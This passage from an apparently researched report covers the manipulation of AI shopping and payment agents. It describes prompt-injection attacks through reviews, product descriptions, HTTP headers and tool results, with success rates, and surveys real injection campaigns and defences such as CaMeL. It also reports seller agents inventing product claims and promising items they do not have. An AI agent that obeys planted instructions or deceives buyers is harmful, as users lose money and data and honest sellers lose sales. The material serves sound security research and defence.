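for attacks on users in NanoBrowser, and slightly more in BrowserUse. These are cases of the "stealthy parasitism" described in the first section. Two kinds of attack fitted this pattern best, namely those that induced a purchase and those that used the agent to write biased reviews. Attacks on ratings were much more visible. They disrupted the user's task more than any others and succeeded less than half the time.

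Agents also missed some attacks because they got lost before reaching the planted text. In one experiment on induced purchases, BrowserUse fell for 70.8% of attacks when it started from the shop's home page and 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their figures may understate the danger to more capable agents, which would reach the planted text more reliably. That follows only if newer agents are no better at resisting the text, and the developers' results in earlier sections suggest that many are better.

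Another experiment tested whether agents notice contradictions by giving a malicious review a star rating that didn't match its angry text, which was left unchanged. The attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% with GPT-5 and stayed at 86.11% with Gemini. The drop is an encouraging sign of GPT-5's judgement, but a real attacker controls both the text and the rating and can easily make them match.

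StakeBench covers one shop and two models that are now old. A GPT-5 judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, though it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. The distinction between victims will probably remain useful longer than the percentages. For example, a planted review may steer an agent to a good coffee grinder. The buyer is hardly harmed, but the seller of a better grinder has lost a sale and will probably never know why.

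### What does a payment signature prove?

Payment companies have long used cryptography to stop outsiders from changing a transaction, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to agents. It uses three signed documents called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate lists the exact items and price, and a payment mandate authorises the transfer. The digital signature on each mandate lets others check that the holder of a secret key approved it and that nobody has altered it since.

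In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether this protects a shopper from a dishonest merchant. They built a working AP2 shop with agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked products sensibly in ten ordinary trials. In another ten, one product's description contained hidden instructions, and the agent ranked that product first every time. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly conflicted with the user's preferences, such as brand.

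The signatures stayed valid throughout, and the notation from the first section shows why. Let $x$ be the user's request and $\mathcal{E}$ the product information, so that the agent proposes the cart

$$m = \mathcal{A}(x, \mathcal{E}).$$

A merchant who changes the product information to $\mathcal{E}'$ gets the agent to propose a different cart, $m' = \mathcal{A}(x, \mathcal{E}')$. The user approves it and signs. Checking the signature requires only $m'$, the signature and the user's public key, not $\mathcal{E}'$ or the cart that an undeceived agent would have proposed. The check would therefore give the same result whether the agent chose a pair of shoes well, chose badly, or followed a stranger's instructions.

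The signatures still stop a merchant from raising the price after the user has approved it, and they leave a record of what the user agreed to. In the version that Debi and colleagues tested, the user had to approve each mandate, so a bad ranking didn't automatically become a bad purchase. An attentive user would reject the wrong brand but would have trouble spotting a slightly worse pair of shoes, because the cart doesn't show the better offers that the agent ranked lower.

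The experiment is small, with one model and one request. If the attack's true success rate were 74%, ten successes in ten trials would still happen about one time in twenty. Debi and colleagues also got the system to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials. But in that test the attacker was a user who typed requests directly to the agent, so the attack didn't come through the agent's surroundings.

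*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a larger study, looked for flaws in the commerce software itself. It examined AP2 and two other platforms, CoralOS and Fetch.ai's uAgents, and listed 33 vulnerabilities that don't depend on the model. For example, one platform gets the account to pay from a remote server and doesn't check whose account it is. An attacker can therefore receive the money even when the agent has chosen the right service at the right price. A better model can't prevent this because the model doesn't choose the account.

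Louck separates these flaws from manipulation, where the result does depend on the model. In 1,440 trials, eight models read a marketplace entry that an attacker had altered to divert payments. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and a Mistral model followed the altered entry in 99% to 100% of trials, GPT-4o in 68%, Llama 3.3 70B in 10%, and two Claude models and Gemini Pro in none. When such an attack works, the payment goes through with valid signatures and a normal-looking audit trail. The models tested are old. The cheap ones did worst, so companies that choose an inexpensive model for routine purchases may be taking the largest risk.

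The total of 33 includes one attack that combines three of the others. Fourteen of the 33 concern AP2, and Louck established nearly all of those by analysing sample code, testing only one on a running system. Three of the fourteen occur only in the Python version of that code. Some of the attacks also require control of a marketplace's server or access to its logs, which ordinary sellers don't have. Still, the study shows that a safe purchase depends on both a sound choice by the agent and software that carries out that choice faithfully.

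### Sellers that exaggerate without an attacker

An agent that writes a seller's listings may start to mislead buyers without anyone asking it to. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a market for real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram, such as a product's price or an account's follower count.

The researchers first ran ten tools for each platform on every item in the test, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions. Then they gave each tool a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's 300-character description before each of 19 rounds. The seller agent knew what its own tool returned, what its rivals' descriptions said, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often, with no mention of exaggeration or honesty. The buyers were agents on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol,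 and they chose tools using only the descriptions.

Sellers on all five models claimed more and more features, including some that their tools usually failed to deliver. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation", because each claim is worth less as claims multiply. It often hurt the best tool:

| Who wrote the descriptions | Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | Best tool's share of choices, Instagram |
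|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | about 63% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

These averages can hide large differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 sellers on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of one buyer agent's choices and 8% of the other's.

Buyers were not always worse off. With sellers running on four of the models, buyers got answers about as often as before, and slightly more often in 11 of 16 markets. They chose the best tool less often but chose other capable tools instead, and longer lists of features seem to have helped them tell the capable tools apart.

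The market broke down with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its sellers' final descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram that contradicted the evidence they had, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. The sellers also copied their most successful rivals. In one round, the descriptions of six tools opened with the same sentence as the description they had imitated. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and mostly chose the first one listed, though the order was random. The buyers' success rate fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

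A short calculation shows how a claim can lose its value. Let $q$ be the share of tools that can do a job, $c$ the share of those tools that claim to do it, and $w$ the share of the remaining tools that make the same claim. The chance that a tool which makes the claim can really do the job is

$$\frac{qc}{qc + (1-q)w}.$$

Suppose three out of ten tools can do a job, and all three are advertised as able to do it. If none of the others are advertised that way, a buyer that trusts the advertising always chooses a tool that works. If all ten are, the buyer chooses a working tool 30% of the time, which is no better than picking at random.

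Tang and colleagues connect this to economic theory about cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that the listener can't check. Every seller gains from being chosen, whatever its tool can do, so in theory all of them will make any claim that wins sales, and buyers will learn nothing from those claims. The theory describes the Gemini markets well but doesn't explain the other 16 of the 20 markets, where the same incentive led to much milder exaggeration. The researchers attribute this to the seller agents' restraint, which also depends on instructions. Adding one sentence asking for accurate claims made the Gemini sellers' exaggeration mild, while a statement that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse.

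### Promises that sellers can't keep

*BazaarBench*, the simulated second-hand marketplace from the first section, covers what happens both before and after a sale. In each market, 100 agents traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied the market, had one of five models control 20 of the agents, and let trading continue for another week under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or orders to exploit other traders.

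Agents running on all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions that told them to be truthful. One GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to two people. Across all models, there were 71 such attempts in the ordinary week and 107 in the week with sales targets and deadlines. The marketplace contributed to the problem because it didn't reserve an item once a seller had accepted an offer.

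Orders to cheat affected some models much more than others. Overall, the share of the sellers' agreed deals that went through with an unavailable or overstated item rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for the newer GPT-5.5 it rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from sales of things the sellers had never owned.

Most of that profit disappears if buyers can inspect items before paying. The researchers recalculated the results assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice the problem and refuse it. Weekly earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat. Real buyers would miss some faults, so the true gain from cheating probably lies between the original and recalculated figures.

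### How this differs from an attack by an outsider

Any seller is a third party to a buyer's agent. A seller that falsely describes a tool or a tablet is therefore steering the agent without commands, whether a person or another agent wrote the description. The false claim does the same damage as one planted by a stranger.

Inflated listings differ from planted reviews and hidden instructions in how they reach the buyer. A planted review comes through a channel meant for other customers' experience, and hidden instructions exploit the way the agent reads a page. An inflated listing appears under the seller's own name, where a sales pitch belongs. In the *Toolflation* markets, the vendor had asked only for more sales and nobody had asked for a false claim, so a search for an intruder or a dishonest employee would find neither.

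Most double promises aren't manipulation. The seller with one tablet may have handled two conversations separately and failed to check its stock, though in some cases agents did consider making the extra promise in their recorded reasoning. The buyer who misses out is harmed either way. Since agents can break deals without being manipulated, a broken deal between two agents isn't good evidence that an outsider set them against each other.

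### Are honest sellers pushed to copy?

When a seller's false claims win customers from a rival, the rival has a reason to make false claims too. Suppose two sellers of coffee grinders have 50 customers each, and a false claim takes 20 customers from a rival that doesn't make one. If only one seller lies, it ends up with 70 customers and the honest seller with 30. If both lie, neither takes customers from the other, but if ten disappointed customers then stop using shopping agents, each seller is left with 45.

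Each seller now gets more customers by lying, whatever the other does (70 instead of 50 if the other is honest, and 45 instead of 30 if the other lies). Yet both would have more customers if neither lied. This is a social dilemma of the kind described earlier, and the customers, who get false information from both sides, have no say in it. Unlike the pricing agents in the previous section, which gained by colluding to compete less, these sellers lose by competing through lies.

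Sellers have no incentive to lie if the lie wins no customers. A restaurant in Microsoft's market would have gained nothing from claiming a false award if all its customers had used Sonnet 4.5. In practice, buyers use many different agents, and a false line in a listing takes almost no effort to write, so it can be profitable even if it fools only a few of them. Sellers have the same incentive to alter product photographs, which fooled some shopping agents, as described in an earlier section.

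The *Toolflation* markets are the best evidence that sellers copy each other. No buyer chose a weak tool (one that could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions) while the vendors' original descriptions were in place. Once the Gemini sellers had copied claims made for better tools, buyers chose weak tools between a quarter and two fifths of the time. Competition gives sellers a reason to copy, but how much they do so has so far depended on the model they run on. Sellers on the other four models could see the same rivals and sales figures, but their descriptions stayed distinct.

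However, all the sellers in each of these markets used the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a restrained seller would respond to a dishonest one. A restrained agent might keep its description accurate and lose sales until its owner replaced it with a less restrained one. The experiment didn't allow sellers to be replaced, but a real vendor whose best product fell from 63% of the market to 11% would probably try another agent.

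Exaggeration also hurts the best seller before it hurts buyers. Mild exaggeration can take sales from the best seller without buyers noticing, as happened with the DeepSeek sellers on Amazon. Buyers start to lose only when sellers' claims become so alike that buyers can't find a capable seller. A marketplace that waits for buyers to complain may therefore act only after its best sellers have lost most of their customers.

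## How much of this happens outside the laboratory?

Anyone can write instructions for AI agents into a web page, so finding such a page proves little by itself. The attack works only if an agent opens the page and obeys the text, and it does harm only if someone then loses money, data or a sale. Most public reports establish only that the text exists. For example, Google's security researchers published a survey of such pages in April 2026. They had searched an archive of web pages and had not observed any agents reading them, although TechForge (2026) then reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents".

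### How many pages contain instructions for agents?

The most complete count comes from Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million sites, or about one in 87,000.

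The study also gives larger totals of 11,722 pages and 2,042 sites. These include results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which the researchers queried specifically for injection phrases, so the larger totals are useful for describing injections but not for estimating how common they are. About half of the 2,042 sites used the same template, nearly always on a single page, so one operator or piece of software could be responsible for much of the total.

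Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 17.6% were in material such as job advertisements that other people had posted on 25 sites. Only 1.8%, or 220 injections, were in comments and similar posts by ordinary users. The survey therefore found few cases like the attacks by reviewers and commenters in earlier sections, though Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

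The researchers also classified all the injections they had found by apparent aim. An injection could have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
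| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of the people who wrote these injections were defending their own sites against unwanted visitors, as security staff do when they plant decoys for intruders. Promotion is the aim closest to the market manipulation described in the previous section, and more than a third of the promotional injections came from a single site.

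Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the results, and people checked them. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance on how to summarise the page, promotion, or attempts to keep AI systems away. One was meant to send AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's author.

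Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their pages and found that 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection. Many of these texts are evidently long-lived. This doesn't show whether injections are becoming more common, because a page that dropped its injection before October 2025 would not be in the sample.

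A third survey covered HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, examined 217,097,223 responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot. On 7,959 sites, a header contained text addressed to AI systems, usually to direct them to another file. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A week later, the company reported finding injection attempts on only two of 113,457 sites that offered a guide file for AI systems. These low counts are more credible because Signals Corps sells protection for agents and has no obvious reason to understate the problem.

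| Survey | Material searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million sites | Injections on 9,676 pages and 285 sites |
| Google | Several snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | Malicious cases up 32% in three months, with no counts |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses | 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, 30 with injection attempts |

All three surveys searched for text that addresses an AI system or resembles a known injection, so none could detect text that steers an agent without giving it commands, such as a false product review. They could also miss a site that sends agents a different page from the one it sends to an archive. Some servers already sort visitors in a way that would allow this. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had labelled the archive's crawler as one.

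An instruction that is rare on the web could still reach many agents. Suppose a million agents each open 100 pages a day, chosen at random from the pages that Khodayari and colleagues searched. Each agent would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years, but together they would encounter about 800 a day. Real agents choose pages that match their tasks, so the true number could be much higher or lower. Attackers could raise it by pushing their pages up the search results.

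### Do agents obey what they find?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by having them summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed models, such as GPT. At the rate for closed models, about five of the 800 daily encounters in the example above would end with the model following the injected instructions, many of which would be pranks.

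The format of the page made a large difference. Small models obeyed the injected instruction 8% of the time when they received only the page's plain text, because plain text doesn't show that the instruction was hidden from human visitors. They obeyed less often when they received the page's code, but this was partly because many pages were too long for them to process. In six runs, a model warned about the injection and obeyed it anyway.

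These were summarising tests, and Khodayari and colleagues say they didn't test complete agents. Andrews tested agents by running three Claude models in the coding program Claude Code against headers that Signals Corps had written. By default, the models noticed the headers and didn't act on them. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are very few, and in those runs the user had in effect given the site permission to instruct the models.

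A better way to find out whether agents obey hidden instructions in real use is to put the instructions on a website and wait for agents to visit. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) did this with invisible text on the pages of a personal website, which asked visiting agents to contact a logging page and name themselves. The log recorded 59 requests over 11 days in April, including 11 from testing and setup, so agents obeyed at most 48 times. Because an ordinary crawler might follow any address it finds without understanding the text, a request counted as a full confirmation only if the visitor also gave a name.

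In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted sending instructions to customers' agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a developer was using an agent with the company's official command-line tool when some of his requests began to fail. Instead of the usual answers, he received text telling the agent to send back details of his computer, its public internet address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud said this was a security measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning such prompts.

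This case is better documented than most. Alibaba Cloud confirmed the practice, and the developer's checks suggested that the text had come from the company's servers. Alibaba Cloud was a third party acting through a tool result, and an agent has more reason to trust a tool result than a stranger's comment. The developer's agent didn't supply the information, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data.

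The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that explanation is also incomplete, because the developer later got the same response from a single request that carried the tool's identifier. Another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

### Payment scams aimed at agents

Some attackers are clearly after money. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that became public in July 2026. Both used keyword-filled pages to rank highly in search results and hid instructions in parts of the page that people don't see.

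The first campaign imitated the documentation for a piece of programming software. The attackers used hidden text to tell coding agents that fixing an error required a three-dollar licence. The page showed agents and human programmers the same options to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the page to ten software repositories, each of which led to a similar site.

The second campaign used a fake version of the site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one and rank it first. Its immediate purpose was to make an agent trust the wrong site, since the page contained no request for the agent to make a payment.

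Zscaler built its own agent to test whether the pages would work, and ran it with 26 models. In the test of the first campaign, the agent had a simulated means of payment with no spending limit, and four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the test of the second, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake DeBank site when it also saw other sources but not the real site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source. No model accepted it when the real DeBank site was available for comparison.

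No real money was at risk in these tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suggested they might have come from earlier attacks. The evidence therefore shows that someone built the pages and that some models would pay under conditions that favored the attack, but not that a customer's agent ever paid. Zscaler nevertheless wrote that its test results demonstrated "measurable real-world impact".

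Later accounts differed in how carefully they treated this point. Mascellino (2026), in a news article with the same title as Zscaler's, described the tests as sandboxed, meaning isolated from real systems and money. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public database of AI incidents with AI-written descriptions. Its entry on the campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), claims that they resulted in "financial losses" and classifies the harm as realised. Zscaler had reported no such losses from manipulated agents, but anyone counting incidents from the database would count this one as a theft.

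Security companies have a commercial interest in this threat, and Zscaler's post ends with the name under which its own product detects the attack. That interest is a reason to look closely when a security company goes from reporting that it found a page to claiming that businesses like the reader's are being attacked. It doesn't justify dismissing the findings themselves, since other researchers can examine the pages.

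The companies' findings also can't simply be added together, because some of them overlap. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild* reproduces a list of sites from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and one of those sites also appears in Zscaler's list. The evidence for organised attackers is mixed. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which suggested to its researchers that the people who wrote the injections were using organised tools.

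### Companies that plant recommendations

The nearest known case of firms using such methods to compete involves ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one of these buttons opens an AI assistant with a prewritten request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it first in future. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free software makes them easy to produce.

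In the first section's notation, the button changes the user's request from $x$ to $x'$ instead of changing the environment $\mathcal{E}$, so this isn't quite an indirect prompt injection. The instruction reaches the assistant as if the user had written it, so a defence that teaches models to distrust web pages would not necessarily help. The user clicks the button expecting a summary and has no reason to think the click might also affect recommendations months later.

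Any lasting effect would come from the assistant's memory. Suppose a user clicks the button on an accounting firm's website in March and asks the same assistant for a good accountant in June. If the assistant saved the instruction, it may recommend that firm without visiting its site again. The user may get poorer advice, and a better accountant may lose a customer. Search Engine Journal contrasts this with Google's AI search, which a Google executive said finds businesses by checking what other sites say about them. An assistant relying on the saved instruction could recommend the firm without that check.

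Microsoft's figures show that companies deployed these prompts for a clear commercial purpose. But the figures count only attempts, so we can't tell from them how many assistants saved the instructions or whether any company lost sales to another. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-written entry, overstates the count, reporting the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

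As with false listings, companies may copy rivals that do this. It also looks less like a crime than like aggressive search engine optimisation, the long-established business of getting websites to rank higher. Search Engine Journal said it was unclear whether AI platforms would treat it as breaking their rules.

### False traffic jams

Outsiders have misled other automated systems in ways that affected many people at once. Navigation apps estimate traffic from the positions of users' phones and from drivers' reports. In 2014, students at the Technion in Israel made the app Waze report a traffic jam that didn't exist by creating fake users with false positions. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 phones through Berlin and made Google Maps show a nearly empty street as congested.

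Those were demonstrations, but some people did the same for practical reasons. The Washington Post reported in 2016 on homeowners near Washington who were tired of commuters using their streets as shortcuts. One of them sent Waze false reports of accidents and other obstructions during rush hour. The app blocked him after about two weeks.

The false reports steered the app without giving it commands, and the students' fake drivers were Sybil identities. A false jam also changes how drivers affect each other, since each car that avoids one street adds to the traffic on another. This resembles the congestion trap described earlier, except that the false signal sends everyone away from a road instead of towards it. But the apps didn't run on language models, and people still decided whether to follow the suggested routes.

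### The Flash Crash

The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 often comes up in discussions of manipulated agents, although its main official explanation involves no deception. US share prices had already fallen that day when they dropped another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission gave a central role to a large sell order from a mutual fund company.

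The fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price. If $V$ is that volume, the program tried to sell

$$0.09\,V$$

contracts in the next minute. The flaw was that $V$ could rise without any increase in the number of willing long-term buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly passed them on to each other. During one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few buyers left.

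The fund really wanted to sell, and the high volume was real. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can cause a cascade by reacting to each other's visible behaviour, but it is not evidence that an outsider can start one with false information.

A separate criminal case did involve deception. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders you intend to cancel before anyone accepts them. Large fake sell orders make it look as if many people want to sell, so other traders, including automated ones, lower their prices. The list of waiting orders is part of a trading program's surroundings, so fake orders can steer the program without giving it commands.

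US authorities said that Sarao was also spoofing on the day of the crash and that his orders contributed to it. Economists have disputed how much they mattered. His guilty plea establishes that a trader deliberately misled others in a largely automated market, but it doesn't establish what caused the crash. The fund's order was genuine and not part of his manipulation, so the crash shouldn't be attributed to him alone.

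### Has anyone steered relations between deployed agents?

As of early December 2026, no public case shows an outsider deliberately influencing how deployed language-model agents treat one another in ordinary use. The scammers in Zscaler's report wanted individual agents to pay them or trust a fake site. Alibaba Cloud wanted information about its customers' agents. The companies in Microsoft's report wanted assistants to recommend them, but there is no sign that they tried to affect how one assistant treated another.

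The closest cases, the vending machine with the forged board minutes and the editable constitution in *Agents of Chaos*, were both tests.

Agents still have few dealings with each other for attackers to disrupt, which may partly explain the lack of cases. In the survey that Wahba reported, only a minority of adults trusted AI to handle transactions for them. Most shops that an agent visits have no agent of their own. Attackers can also make money more simply by deceiving one agent at a time.

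But such an attack could also go unrecognised. If a false report made two companies' purchasing agents stop trusting each other, each company would see only that its own agent had reasonably decided to buy elsewhere. Finding the cause would require records from both companies, which may be rivals, and a copy of the report as the agents saw it.

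## Which defences work, and who is responsible when they fail?

A planted review can cost a shopper money only if the model follows the review's instructions or treats its claims as true, any filter misses it, the agent has the permissions the attacker needs, and anyone who must approve the purchase does so. Developers can work on each of these points, but this usually makes the agent slower, more expensive or less useful.

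### Training the model

Google DeepMind (2025) calls its training against injections "model hardening". An automated attacker writes realistic injections that target private information, and developers train Gemini on them to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's request. Google DeepMind reported no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, it also keeps running adaptive attackers against past, current and future versions of the model.

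SecurityWeek reported that, in an email scenario, an attack that revises its text until something works succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, so it is still effective against the newer model. This training may not account for the whole drop, because the two models also differ in other ways.

Ordinary benchmark scores may not fully show how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. People often want an agent to follow instructions that it finds in a document, such as a recipe or an installation guide. A model that ignored all instructions in documents couldn't do this, so models have to learn which ones the user would endorse, and an attacker can imitate those.

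Training can also protect a model against some injections but leave it vulnerable to closely related ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weakness as text that staff paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives inside the user's own message, so a customer's email that an employee copies into the chat is no longer marked as coming from someone else.

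### Screening what comes in and what goes out

A separate classifier can inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an instruction. Google combines such classifiers with software that removes suspicious links, because a hijacked assistant can leak private data by putting it in a web address. Anthropic's "auto mode", the default in Claude Code, uses one set of classifiers to inspect incoming content and another to block actions that look dangerous, so an attack has to get past both.

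Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how much this helps. The table gives its results for Fable 5.1, the public version. The safeguards in the last column consist of the incoming check alone, except in the browser test, which used both.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
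| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use through a screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The incoming check stopped more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have worked, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. A filter like this protects much better against someone who gets one try than against someone who gets 200.

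No attack succeeded in the browser test, but that test was easier to pass. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past auto mode. The sample is also small enough that the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 2.7%.

Another safeguard, Fable 5.1's filter against hacking requests, also made the agent weaker. It hands suspicious requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter handed over roughly 64% of requests, and these included every attack that succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests directly. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter may have diverted the attacks that were most likely to work. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

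The main cost of screening is false alarms, and the rarity of real attacks makes them worse than you might expect. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one web page in 124,000. Suppose a filter catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags only one honest page in a thousand. If an agent opened pages at random, the chance that a flagged page really contained an injection would be

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{1}{124{,}000}}{0.99 \times \frac{1}{124{,}000} + 0.001 \times \frac{123{,}999}{124{,}000}} \approx 0.8\%.$$

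More than 99% of alarms would be false. An agent that stopped at each one would irritate its user for little benefit, and one that skipped the page instead might miss the best coffee grinder. A smaller share of alarms would be false for an agent that often visits places where attackers are active.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Both defences above depend on a model recognising an attack. A developer can instead assume that some attack will succeed and limit the damage. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) gives a strict version of this principle: once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

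Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a looser version. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. A shopping agent that reads reviews and holds a payment card has all three, so under this rule it needs human supervision.

AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, lets researchers measure how well such limits work. It contains 97 ordinary tasks in email, messaging, banking and travel booking, and 629 security tests that combine those tasks with injections. In one defence, the agent names the tools it will need before it reads anything untrusted, and software switches off the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% for an agent on GPT-4o. The defence doesn't stop attacks that need only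 the tools required for the user's task, such as an attack that sends an email when the user's task also involves sending one. This was the case in 17% of the tests.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

CaMeL closes much of that gap. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a software layer around existing models, which need no changes.

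Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the details are in the shared meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Bob's address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
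3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as Bob's address, the interpreter gives the notes to a "quarantined" model. This model can read strangers' text but has no tools. It returns the address in a fixed format, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the call would break the policy, it stops or asks the user.

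The first step changes the structure of the agent. In the first section's notation, an ordinary agent chooses each action from a history $h_t$ that mixes the user's request with strangers' text. In CaMeL, the program $\pi$ depends on the request alone:

$$\pi = \mathcal{P}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the privileged model. Someone who changes the environment from $\mathcal{E}$ to $\mathcal{E}'$ can't add a line to the program, however persuasive the text.

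They can still change the values that the program works with. Suppose a stranger edits the notes and replaces Bob's address with their own. The program would then send the document to the wrong person without departing from the plan, and the labels exist to prevent this. If the interpreter computes a value $w$ from two others, $u$ and $v$, then

$$\mathrm{sources}(w) = \mathrm{sources}(u) \cup \mathrm{sources}(v), \qquad \mathrm{readers}(w) = \mathrm{readers}(u) \cap \mathrm{readers}(v).$$

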